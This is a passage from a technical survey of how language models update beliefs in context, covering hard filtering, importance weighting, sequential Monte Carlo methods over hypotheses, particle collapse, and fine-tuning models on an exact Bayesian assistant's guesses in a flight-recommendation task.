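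Such mistakes may be rarer in these experiments than in practice, because in the main tests the same model generated both the questions and the answers. Suppose the model wrongly classifies penguins as unable to swim. If the hidden animal is a penguin and the question is whether it can swim, the model outputs "no". The filter uses the same model, so it finds this answer consistent with a penguin and keeps the correct animal. A person would answer "yes", and the filter would then reject the correct animal.

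Choudhury and colleagues also tested pairs in which one model asked questions and another answered, and BED-LLM still outperformed the other methods. This is better evidence for practical use, but it only partly addresses the problem, because two language models may share misconceptions that a human player would not have.

### Noisy answers and the fixed threshold

With a threshold of 0.2, the filter treats an answer with a probability of 0.19 as a contradiction and one with a probability of 0.21 as full agreement. This works well for questions like "Is the person male?" but badly for evidence that only makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less likely.

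In the two-coin example, the filter never rejects either coin, because even the least likely result, a tail from the biased coin, has a probability of 0.2. With equal weights, the belief in each coin stays at 50% after any number of flips. A threshold of 0.3 would be too strict, because a single tail would permanently eliminate the biased coin.

The filter can reverse the correct ranking. Suppose one hypothesis gives nine of ten answers a probability of 0.9 and the tenth a probability of 0.15, while a rival gives all ten a probability of 0.6. The first hypothesis has almost ten times the likelihood of the rival, but the filter rejects it because of the one surprising answer and keeps the rival.

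A filter can also make a good belief worse when answers are noisy. If the in-context belief already gives an unlikely hypothesis the correct small probability, rejecting it counts the surprising answer a second time. Filbry and colleagues argue that discarding a viable hypothesis is worse than keeping a refuted one. This favours a low threshold, but a lower threshold lets more wrong hypotheses through. *CA-BED*, a related method for conversations, instead represents uncertainty on a continuous scale, because people's answers can be ambiguous or incomplete.

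Questions about taste are a harder test than questions about animals. Choudhury and colleagues also used BED-LLM to recommend films to 200 simulated users after asking each user five multiple-choice questions with five options each. Each hypothesis was a paragraph describing the user's taste. If a description didn't cover the subject of a question, the model might give each option a probability of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, the slightest lean towards an option the user didn't choose would then be enough to reject the description. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of the alternatives tested, but the experiment did not include a version with raw beliefs, so it does not show whether filtering helped.

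### What equal weights discard

Weighting the hypotheses equally corrects a model that is too sure of Van Gogh, but it also discards any real knowledge about which targets are common. For example, a player in an ordinary game is far more likely to choose a dog than a quoll, a small Australian marsupial.

Suppose seven animals fit the history, and the correct probability is 0.70 for the dog and 0.05 for each of the others. Asking "Is it a dog?" would provide 0.88 bits of information, while a question that separates the dog and two other animals from the remaining four would provide 0.72 bits. With equal weights, the estimates become 0.59 and 0.99 bits respectively, so BED-LLM would choose the less informative question.

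This loss probably had little effect on the 20 Questions results. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model for 100 animals with very high taxonomic diversity, and its list included the quoll, the uakari and the blue dragon sea slug. Each target appeared once, so a common animal was no more likely to be the answer than a rare one. An equal prior suits such a test better than it suits a game in which a person chooses the animal freely.

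Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may need a specified prior and unequal weights to preserve prior knowledge as data accumulates. Unequal weights could also reflect how well each hypothesis predicts the answers, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do.

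## What do weighted particles add to filtering?

Particle methods replace the filter's pass-or-fail check with weights that reflect how well each hypothesis fits the evidence. A particle is one sampled hypothesis with a weight, and the belief in a hypothesis is the total weight of its particles. A surprising answer can then lower a hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. In the earlier example, the filter rejected the better of two hypotheses because of one unlikely answer. With even prior odds, weighting gives that hypothesis 0.91 and its rival 0.09.

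### Importance weights

These weights come from importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution in order to represent another. Here the target is the posterior, and the distribution that supplies the samples is the proposal, q(θ). Each sampled hypothesis gets the weight

w(θ) ∝ p(θ) p(h | θ) / q(θ)

A particle's weight is the prior times the likelihood of its hypothesis θ, divided by the probability of proposing θ. The numerator is the same as in Bayes' rule. The division corrects for how often the proposal supplies each hypothesis. If two hypotheses have the same prior times likelihood but one is proposed four times as often, each of its samples counts a quarter as much.

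When the samples come from the prior, q(θ) equals p(θ) and the two cancel, so the weight is just the likelihood. But a language model usually proposes hypotheses after reading the evidence, so its proposals already favour hypotheses that fit. Weighting them by the likelihood alone counts the evidence twice. For example, if a model sees three heads and proposes the fair and biased coins with the correct posterior probabilities, this weighting makes those probabilities wrong.

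| | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0625 | 0.256 |
| Share of proposals | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Belief using the full weight | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Belief using the likelihood alone | 0.056 | 0.944 |

The full weight is about 0.32 for both coins, so applying it leaves the correct proposals unchanged. Weighting by the likelihood alone produces the belief that would be right after six heads.

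In principle, the division could also undo hypothesis collapse. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely people, the collapsed model named one person in 60% of samples and each of 95 others in about 0.04%, so a sample naming one of those 95 should get about 1,400 times the weight of a sample naming the favourite. With weights this uneven, 200 samples are only as useful as about nine drawn evenly from the 100 people. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of importance sampling, in which most samples may get negligible weight when the proposal does not cover the target well.

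### Effective sample size

Suppose three hypotheses have equal prior probability, and an observation has probability 0.9 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0.1 under the third. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.6, gives weights of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. The effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ², is the effective number of hypotheses from earlier, now computed from particle weights. The table shows how it changes when the same observation repeats.

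| Observations | First | Second | Third | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would reject the third hypothesis and leave the other two at 0.5 each, no matter how many times the observation repeated.

The fall in effective sample size correctly reflects the evidence, which favours the first hypothesis. It becomes a problem when the three particles represent a much larger space of hypotheses. Two of them then use computing time without affecting the belief, while better hypotheses may be missing.

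### Propose, reweight, resample, revise

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, addresses this by changing the set of particles as observations arrive:

1. Propose an initial set of hypotheses.
2. After each observation, multiply every weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, often half the number of particles, resample. This means drawing a new set from the old one with replacement, picking each particle with a probability equal to its weight, and then making all the weights equal.
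4. Revise some of the particles, correct their weights for the revision, and return to step 2.

Resampling after the table's second observation would produce on average 2.06 copies of the first hypothesis, 0.92 of the second and 0.03 of the third. The numbers of copies replace the weights, so the average belief stays the same.

Engineers first used these methods to track moving targets such as aircraft, where copies of a particle drift apart as the model simulates the movement. A hidden rule or animal stays the same, so three copies of one guessed rule are no more useful than a single copy until something revises them. A language model can do this by rewriting the text, but that takes a lot of computation. Classical particle filters use between 100 and 100,000 particles, according to *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026), while methods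 that need several model calls per particle often use only ten or a few dozen.

### LLM-SMC-S: rules in plain language

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), by Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind called LLM-SMC-S. Its main test was a version of the game Zendo. The player sees a scene of coloured blocks that obeys a hidden rule, builds seven more scenes, learns whether each one obeys the rule, and then classifies eight new scenes.

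Each particle is a rule in English. GPT-4 Turbo proposes the rules, GPT-3.5 translates them into code, and software runs the code on the scenes to compute the likelihood. The prior favours rules with fewer words. After each experiment, the language model revises only the rules that fit worst. In one game, the short rule "There must be a blue block" lasted until a scene with a blue block touching a green one turned out not to obey the hidden rule. The model then changed it to require a blue block touching a red one.

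The weight of a revised rule θ′ is

w′ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ γ′(θ′) r(θᵢ | θ′) / [γ(θᵢ) q(θ′)]

Here γ is the prior times the likelihood of the earlier data, and γ′ also includes the newest observation. r describes which old rule θᵢ the new one might have come from. The researchers make r uniform, so only γ′(θ′) and q(θ′) vary between new rules in the formula. The weight is therefore proportional to γ′(θ′)/q(θ′), which is the importance weight again.

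They also avoid calculating the probability that a language model would write a given rule. The software puts the current rules and the model's revisions in one list and draws from it uniformly. Every rule on the list has the same probability q of being drawn, so q cancels and each rule's weight is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

The method comes with a proof that it preserves proper weighting. A particle is properly weighted if, for every function f,

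E[w f(θ)] = Z E_posterior[f(θ)]

where Z is the overall probability of the data. In words, the weighted particles give the right totals on average over many runs. The proof works because q appears twice, once as the chance of drawing a hypothesis and once in the denominator of its weight. In the coin example, the biased coin comes up with probability q and gets a weight of 0.256/q, so it contributes 0.256 on average whatever q is.

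A hypothesis with no chance of being drawn (q = 0) contributes nothing. The proof therefore holds only if every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability can be drawn, which excludes any rule missing from the list. As the method is implemented, the weights are correct only relative to the other rules on the list. Proper weighting also holds only on average, so a single run with few particles can be far off.

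The table gives the average score out of eight in Zendo and the share of 20 tasks solved perfectly in a second game about working out which objects activate a machine. "Strict" rules have no exceptions, while "noisy" rules can sometimes be wrong.

| Method | Zendo score | Machine tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | 0% |
| People | 5.26 | not tested |
| LLM-SMC-S, noisy rules | 5.35 | 15% |
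| All the data at once, strict rules | 6.01 | 10% |
| All the data at once with refinement, strict rules | 6.18 | 15% |
| LLM-SMC-S, strict rules | 6.55 | 35% |

LLM-SMC-S did best, but these results provide little evidence about the value of weights. The two methods that process all the data at once also use importance weights, so the comparison measures the benefit of revising rules as data arrives. Strict rules give every observation a probability of zero or one, so the most accurate version is a hard filter with a preference for short rules. The version with graded likelihoods did much worse, which is unsurprising because the hidden rules had no exceptions. LLM-SMC-S also lost its advantage in Zendo when it made one model call per round instead of five, scoring 6.15 against 6.16 for the simplest comparison method.

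The particles made a larger difference to the choice of experiments. Picking the scene with the highest expected information gain over the particles led to the score of 6.55, compared with 5.84 for random scenes and 4.72 for scenes the language model picked.

### Pairing language with code

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algorithm as a model of human learning. Each particle now consists of an English description and a Python program. The length of the description determines the prior, and running the program on the examples gives the likelihood.

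One test used 250 hidden rules for turning one list of numbers into another. Limited to five proposals, the model predicted people's accuracy on each rule better than an older program-search method did with 500,000. The model matched people less closely when it processed all the examples at once instead of one by one.

Another test asked which numbers from 1 to 100 belong to an unknown category. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle on numbers around 30 and stick with that category even as later examples point to multiples of three. When 31 comes second to last, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The particle model showed the same anchoring. Distracting people with a memory task strengthened their anchoring, and cutting the model from 70 particles to 20 reproduced that effect.

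The two sequences contain the same seven numbers, so a Bayesian who treats the order as irrelevant would end with the same belief after either one. The particle model matches people here because it departs from Bayes' rule in a similar way, so the match is not evidence of Bayesian updating. Using fewer particles makes the departure larger.

### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

Particles can also be complete predictive models. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) builds on a method that stores a model as a written prompt, such as a rule for classifying sequences of numbers. One language model uses the prompt to make predictions, and another revises it after seeing the errors. The original method keeps a single prompt and accepts every revision, so a bad revision can overwrite a good rule. In 15 runs of the original method on a straight-line problem, the squared error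 ranged from 1.08 to 48.30.

The Verbalized Particle Posterior (VPP) keeps ten prompts and has two versions. VPP-MH is based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a change from θ to θ′ and accepts it with probability

min{1, [p(h | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(h | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]}

VPP-MH keeps only the ratio of likelihoods on the current batch of ten examples, and drops the priors and the proposal probabilities. A revision that fits the batch better always replaces the old prompt, while one that fits much worse rarely does.

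VPP-SMC uses sequential Monte Carlo, with weights

w(θ) ∝ exp[log p(recent data | θ) / β]

where β falls from 10 to 1 during training. In classification tasks, a correct label has a likelihood of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. One extra mistake therefore divides a prompt's weight by only 1.3 at first, but by 19 at the end. The method resamples when the effective sample size falls below five. The language model then makes small changes to the better prompts and bolder changes to the worse ones.

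The table averages results over three random seeds with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The first three rows show squared error, where lower is better, and the last two show accuracy.

| Task | One run of the original | Five runs combined equally | Best of five runs | VPP-MH | VPP-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 5.87 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Polynomial | 74.77 | 28.31 | 4.44 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
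| Sine curve | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Is the sum of the digits even? | 87.2% | 67.2% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Does the sequence contain a zero? | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The digit-sum task gives the clearest case for weights. At least one of the five original runs found the right rule each time, but with equal votes the others outvoted it. Likelihood weights prevent this. However, the evidence is noisy, since VPP-MH with ten particles scored 90.6% on this task in the main comparison, 97.2% in a test of the acceptance step and about 76% in a test of the number of particles. VPP-SMC took about 16 times as long as one original run and about three times as long as five.

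Zhang and colleagues do not present either version as an exact sampler. They describe the reweighting in VPP-SMC as pragmatic and say it is not a formal sequential Monte Carlo sampler, because it does not track the weight ratios from one intermediate distribution to the next. VPP-SMC also computes the weights from only the latest 40 examples, although the training set has 100. They say that dropping the prior and proposal ratios in VPP-MH breaks detailed balance, the condition that makes a Metropolis–Hastings chain converge to the posterior.

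Without the proposal ratio, a particle can spend too much time on the rules the language model tends to propose. Suppose rules A and B fit equally well and have equal priors, but the language model changes A into B on 90% of attempts and B into A on only 10%. The likelihood ratio is always one, so VPP-MH accepts every change, and a particle spends 90% of its time on B instead of the correct 50%. The full formula would accept a change from A to B only one time in nine, which would bring the time on B back to 50%.

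### How a particle filter collapses

In the digit-sum task, the final VPP-SMC particles agreed on every test sequence. They were right, but ten copies of a wrong rule would also agree. The effective sample size doesn't detect such duplication after resampling, because the weights are equal and ten equally weighted copies of one rule give the maximum value of ten. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the balance of the weights from the number of original particles that still have descendants. A simple check is to merge identical hypotheses and add their weights before computing the effective sample size.

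In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) prove that resampling can entrench an early interpretation even when no new evidence supports it. Each particle is one grammatical reading of the sentence so far. They study garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which readers first take "raced" as the main verb and have to reinterpret it at "fell".

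In their main example, the favoured reading starts with a probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The words that follow fit both equally well, so neither probability should change. But each round of resampling draws particles at random from the previous set, so a reading that disappears cannot return. The table shows how often the less likely reading is missing.

| Particles | Missing from the first set | Missing after one round of resampling |
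|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 48% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 3% |

If resampling continues indefinitely, every run ends with a single reading, which is the favoured one in 80% of runs. The favoured reading's average share over many runs stays at 0.8. The predictions therefore pass a martingale test on average, even though each run becomes certain without evidence.

Resampling increases the loss on the word that settles which reading is correct. In the example, this word has a probability of 0.5 under the less likely reading and 0.004 under the favoured one. A reader who keeps both readings at their proper probabilities has a log loss of 2.27 nats on the word. Endless resampling raises the average loss to 4.56 nats. Each round of resampling adds an amount roughly inversely proportional to the number of particles, so doubling the particles about halves the increase per round.

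Maina-Kilaas and Levy assume that resampling happens after every word. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low would avoid this case, because uninformative words leave the weights equal. It would not help if early evidence were misleading or if the weights exaggerated the strength of that evidence.

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed this second problem in mathematics. Their particles are partial solutions, and a separate model scores how likely each one is to lead to the right answer. Early scores were often overconfident, so resampling copied a few high-scoring partial solutions and deleted others that might have succeeded.

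### Revision moves and gentler resampling

One remedy is to revise particles after resampling so that the copies differ. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) does this with Metropolis–Hastings steps in text generation. With the full acceptance formula, these steps add variety without changing the distribution the particles represent. Revisions that a language model makes freely may change that distribution. They can introduce a good hypothesis that was missing, but they can also replace a valid minority hypothesis with another variant of the leading one.

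Another remedy is to make resampling less severe. Giannone and colleagues flatten the resampling probabilities when the effective sample size is low, and reduce the flattening as the solution progresses. On 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70.3% to 71.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With only 128 problems, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points.

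Flattening the weights has the same effect as ignoring part of the evidence. In the three-hypothesis example, taking the square root of the weights after two observations and rescaling them gives 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, the same weights as after one observation. This helps if the scores are overconfident, but if the likelihoods are accurate, it makes the belief underconfident unless later weights correct for it.

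Ahmadi and colleagues preserve variety without this side effect. Ordinary resampling makes all weights equal, so a particle with a small weight usually disappears. Their method, Chopthin, instead limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, to about 5.8 in their experiments. It splits very heavy particles into copies, leaves moderate ones alone, and keeps light ones with a probability proportional to their weight. Light particles that survive gain weight to make up for the chance of deletion, so the average belief doesn't change.

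Tests of Chopthin used three language models and five reasoning benchmarks, again with partial solutions as particles. In 13 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, the final set contained at least one correct answer more often with Chopthin than with ordinary resampling.

### When the proposal probability is unknown

The full importance weight requires q(θ), and for text this is sometimes easy to compute. If a model writes a hypothesis directly and reveals its token probabilities, q for that exact wording is their product. Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this to speed up text generation. A small model drafts several continuations, and a large model reweights them by the ratio of its own probability to the small model's. The mean squared error of one round is at most proportional to

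(1 + χ²) / N

where N is the number of particles and χ² measures the mismatch between the two models. For the collapsed distribution over 100 people, 1 + χ² is about 23, which is why 200 samples were worth only about nine. Emara and colleagues have no such bound for many rounds of resampling.

Hypotheses from chat models are usually harder to weight. The provider may hide the token probabilities, the model may reach the same hypothesis through different reasoning, and one hypothesis can have many wordings. Wahl and colleagues face this problem with ModelSMC, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and revises programs that simulate scientific systems. They derive the exact weight, which requires dividing by the proposal probability, but leave out the division because they can't compute that probability. Their proof that the particles converge to the posterior applies only to an idealised version,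 which assumes that every plausible program has some chance of appearing, the weights are bounded, the new particles are independent after resampling, and the likelihoods are exact.

The omission matters because the language model receives feedback on how well earlier programs fitted the data. Its proposals therefore already reflect the evidence, and the weights count that evidence again. Programs that survive unchanged are also reweighted by the full likelihood in every iteration. If each iteration includes resampling, likelihood odds of 1.5 to 1 grow to 3.4 to 1 after three iterations.

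A version with only one particle found better-fitting programs than the full population did in all three tasks, but it could not show how many different programs the data support.

The table shows what each kind of weighting approaches as the number of particles grows, assuming exact likelihoods and proposals that cover the plausible hypotheses.

| Source of the hypotheses | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
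| The prior, before the model sees the data | Likelihood | The posterior |
| The model after it sees the data, with q known | Prior × likelihood / q | The posterior |
| Uniform draws from a list | Prior × likelihood | The posterior restricted to that list |
| The model after it sees the data, with q unknown | Likelihood | The posterior for a prior equal to q, which already includes the evidence |

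Even in the last case, a hypothesis with zero likelihood gets zero weight, so weighting still removes every hypothesis that a hard filter would. Software can also merge duplicates, ignore how often each hypothesis appeared, and weight each distinct hypothesis by an explicit prior times its likelihood. This turns the last case into the third and makes the odds between any two listed hypotheses correct. Someone must specify the prior, such as the preference for short rules in LLM-SMC-S.

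An exact Metropolis–Hastings step is also possible if the proposals come from the prior. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) rewrites part of a text with the same model that defines the prior, so the model's probabilities cancel and the method doesn't need access to them. To do the same for hypotheses, the model would have to revise them without seeing the evidence. VPP-MH's simple acceptance rule would be exact if each proposal were a fresh draw from the prior and the likelihood covered all the data. But few such proposals would fit a long history, so making the step exact this way would waste many model calls.

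Even when the proposal q cancels out of the calculation, errors in approximating the likelihood can distort the weights. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) examines a method in which q cancels because a language model writes statistical programs without seeing the data. The likelihood of each program is too hard to compute exactly, so the method approximates it. Xu wrote the same standard model, of coaching effects in eight schools, in two mathematically equivalent ways, which should receive equal weight. A simple approximation gave one version 6.1 times the weight of the other. With the more accurate approximation that the method uses, the ratio was 1.9 for eight schools and 8.9 for a larger problem with 64 groups. Language models tend strongly towards one form or the other, with the share of programs in one form ranging from 0% to 100% across six models,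 and these tendencies can change which hypothesis gets the most weight. Xu's fix is to generate equivalent versions of each program, check that they match, and keep the most accurate approximation among them.

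## Can training make in-context updates more Bayesian?

Filtering and weighting correct a model's hypotheses without changing the model, but they require extra model calls. Fine-tuning might improve the updates themselves. Pretraining already rewards Bayesian predictions to some extent, but only for the mixture of text in the training data. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned models to copy the exact posterior on a task where a program can compute it.

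### A flight recommendation task with an exact posterior

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user chose. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user has a hidden preference for each feature, with five possible values from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high ones), and chooses the flight with the highest score:

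score = Σ preference × feature value

Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. Qiu and colleagues wrote an ordinary program, the Bayesian assistant, that starts by giving all 624 equal probability and discards those who would have chosen a different flight than the user did. This is hard filtering with a complete list and a perfect checker, so it gives the exact posterior. The assistant then averages the preferences of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

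Suppose the first three flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheapest. This rules out the 250 users who prefer higher prices and leaves 374, whose average preference is about −0.5 for price and zero for everything else. The assistant therefore recommends the cheapest flight in the next round. Later choices may show that the user cares more about departure time.

After each round, the researchers tested every system on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing is right 33% of the time. The assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five, and people's rose from 39% to 47%. Gemma-2-9B stayed at 37%. The best of the eight language models, Llama-3.3-70B, rose from 45% to 58%. Neither 30 rounds of evidence nor a request to reason step by step helped Gemma much. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained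 models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Gemma had trouble using beliefs as well as forming them. Even when the prompt described the assistant's own posterior in words, Gemma's recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

### Why educated guesses teach more than true answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version, oracle teaching, the recommendations in the training text always matched the user's choices. In the other, Bayesian teaching, they came from the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

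| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on true answers | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Models learn more from wrong guesses than from right answers. According to the log-loss derivation, a model trained on enough true answers should also learn the posterior predictive, so the difference is probably in how much it learns from each example when data is limited.

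Suppose 100 possible users remain after two rounds. In the next round, 50 of them would choose flight 1, 30 flight 2 and 20 flight 3. The assistant therefore recommends flight 1. With unlimited data, a model trained on true answers would learn the 50/30/20 split, and its top choice would also be flight 1. But few histories occur twice in 6,240 conversations, so the model usually sees only one answer for each. Half the time, that answer is flight 2 or 3, because of preferences that the history does not reveal. After the first round, the assistant's guess depends only on the history, so a model trained on these guesses sees in each example which choice the evidence best supports.

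Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers help only by preventing the model from memorising its training data. When they replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the assistant's error rate, accuracy after five rounds was 45%, compared with 76% from Bayesian teaching. The second was that the assistant's prior gave the model an advantage because that prior exactly matched the mix of test users. But Gemma still reached 71% when the assistant started from Gemma's own skewed prior, and 66% when it started from the opposite of that prior.

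The trained models agreed with the assistant on about 80% of recommendations, but they still did not respond fully to strong evidence. As the users' choices became more informative, the assistant's accuracy approached 100%, while the trained Gemma's levelled off.

### Transfer to hotels, shopping and people

The training conversations covered all 624 kinds of user, so the results above test new flights but not new kinds of preference. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested the flight-trained models on a hotel task with the same structure and on a task using real products from a shopping site, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

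| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on true answers | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The shopping results matter more, because it is hard to list the possible preferences or write a Bayesian assistant for them. Training directly on shopping conversations gave 81% to 84%, so flight training produced only part of the improvement possible on shopping. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of flight training was not statistically significant on this task.

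Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to choose flights. The models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses predicted these choices better than the assistant did. But the assistant is a hard filter, so a single careless choice can eliminate the correct preferences, and people's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The result therefore does not mean that the models improved on Bayes' rule. A Bayesian program that allowed for mistakes would be a fairer comparison.

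### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker

van Steenkiste and Linzen write that these results suggest language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference. Better recommendations alone can't establish this, because a model could reach them by another route. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the inside of Qiu and colleagues' models. They set four requirements: the model behaves like the Bayesian assistant, represents the same beliefs, uses those beliefs, and turns them into a choice as the assistant does. The table gives their main results for Gemma-2-9B.

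| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the assistant's guesses | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Agreement with the assistant's recommendation | 0.84 (met) | 0.69 (met) |
| Representation | KL divergence of decoded beliefs after four rounds | 0.25 (met) | 0.40 (met) |
| Causal use | Correct response to a replaced belief, where 0.5 means no response | 0.77 (partly met) | 0.52 (not met) |
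| Choice from belief | Agreement gained when a program makes the choice from the decoded beliefs | 0.02 (partly met) | 0.09 (not met) |

The original Gemma failed all four. The model trained on true answers had lower agreement with the assistant but passed the behavioural test because it responded to changes in the evidence as a Bayesian should. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, and replacing three of the user's choices with random ones lowered both models' agreement with the assistant.

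The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The other model's averages were 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues describe both trained models as too decisive, because they gave their top-ranked flight an average probability of 0.74 and 0.72, compared with the assistant's 0.46. But the 0.46 comes from a formula that converts scores into probabilities, with a sharpness that the researchers set, and is not an estimate of the assistant's chance of being right. The assistant's top choice matched the user's in 81% of cases, so a probability of 0.74 is not necessarily overconfident.

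**Representation.** To look for beliefs inside a network, the researchers used linear probes. At each layer, a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a separate, very simple model trained to predict something from that list, here the assistant's probabilities for the five possible values of a preference:

decoded belief = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only W and b, not the language model. Softmax turns the five resulting numbers into probabilities. If such a simple formula recovers the assistant's belief, the network must contain that information in an accessible form.

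The beliefs could be decoded from about layer 15 of 42 onward. A uniform belief would diverge from the assistant's by roughly 0.66, so the Bayes-trained model's 0.25 is much closer but not an exact match. After the fifth round, the divergences were 0.35 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.45 for the one trained on true answers. Decoding a belief with a probe does not show that the model uses it. In individual cases, more accurate decoded beliefs were not associated with recommendations closer to the assistant's.

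**Causal use.** The next test changed the belief and checked whether the recommendation followed. For each feature and direction, such as a preference for long flights, the researchers averaged the network's internal numbers over 500 conversations where the assistant held that belief most strongly. They blended this average, v, into a new conversation:

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v

They then made the same change to the assistant's belief and compared the two recommendations. The score averages accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. Blending in random numbers of the same size had almost no effect, so the response depended on the content of the belief.

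The intervention had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers to work well, which suggests that the network stores the belief in many places. The researchers chose these settings for the Bayes-trained model, so the other model's score of 0.52 could partly reflect a belief stored at other tokens or layers.

A related experiment tested whether the network updates after each round or combines all the evidence at the end. Both methods give the same posterior in theory. The researchers blocked some of the attention between tokens so that the network could use only one method. Agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the network could only combine the rounds at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only pass a belief from round to round. The network seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end, but neither method fully describes what it does.

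Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the assistant's scoring rule to the beliefs decoded from each model. For the Bayes-trained model, this raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86, so most of its remaining error seems to lie in its beliefs, or in the probe's reading of them, rather than in how it chooses. For the model trained on true answers, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so that model contained useful information that its recommendations did not reflect.

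Exchanging beliefs between the two models gave a similar result. The other model's score on the replacement test rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it received the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, and the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it received the other model's beliefs. Better beliefs closed only part of the gap, which suggests that Bayesian teaching also improves how a model uses beliefs. Some of the shortfall could instead come from the transfer itself, if the two networks encode the same belief differently.

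The results for causal use and choice depend on the model. Replacing beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama than in Gemma and almost none in Qwen. The scoring rule also improved agreement about as much in the Bayes-trained Qwen (0.07) as in the version trained on true answers (0.06). Qiu and colleagues had found a similar exception when they applied the assistant's scoring rule to the models' stated preferences. Bayesian teaching raised accuracy from 48% to 72% for Gemma but only from 34% to 36% for Qwen. Qwen learned to recommend better flights, but there were no clear signs that it was using better beliefs.

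### Training an agent to carry several hypotheses

Bayesian teaching doesn't constrain how the network stores its beliefs. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a dedicated place to store competing hypotheses. LAMB is designed for agents acting in environments they can only partly observe. For example, an agent looking for a laptop may have found the dresser empty but still need to check the bed, a drawer and a shelf.

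LAMB replaces the growing record of past actions with one shared vector, c, for what the agent has learned, and eight further vectors, δ₁ to δ₈, for possible states of the world. Each δᵢ has a weight wᵢ. Together they work like a small set of particles, except that each hypothesis is a list of numbers instead of a sentence. After each action, the system does the following:

1. It calculates how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome, as log p(outcome | c, δᵢ) minus the average over all eight.
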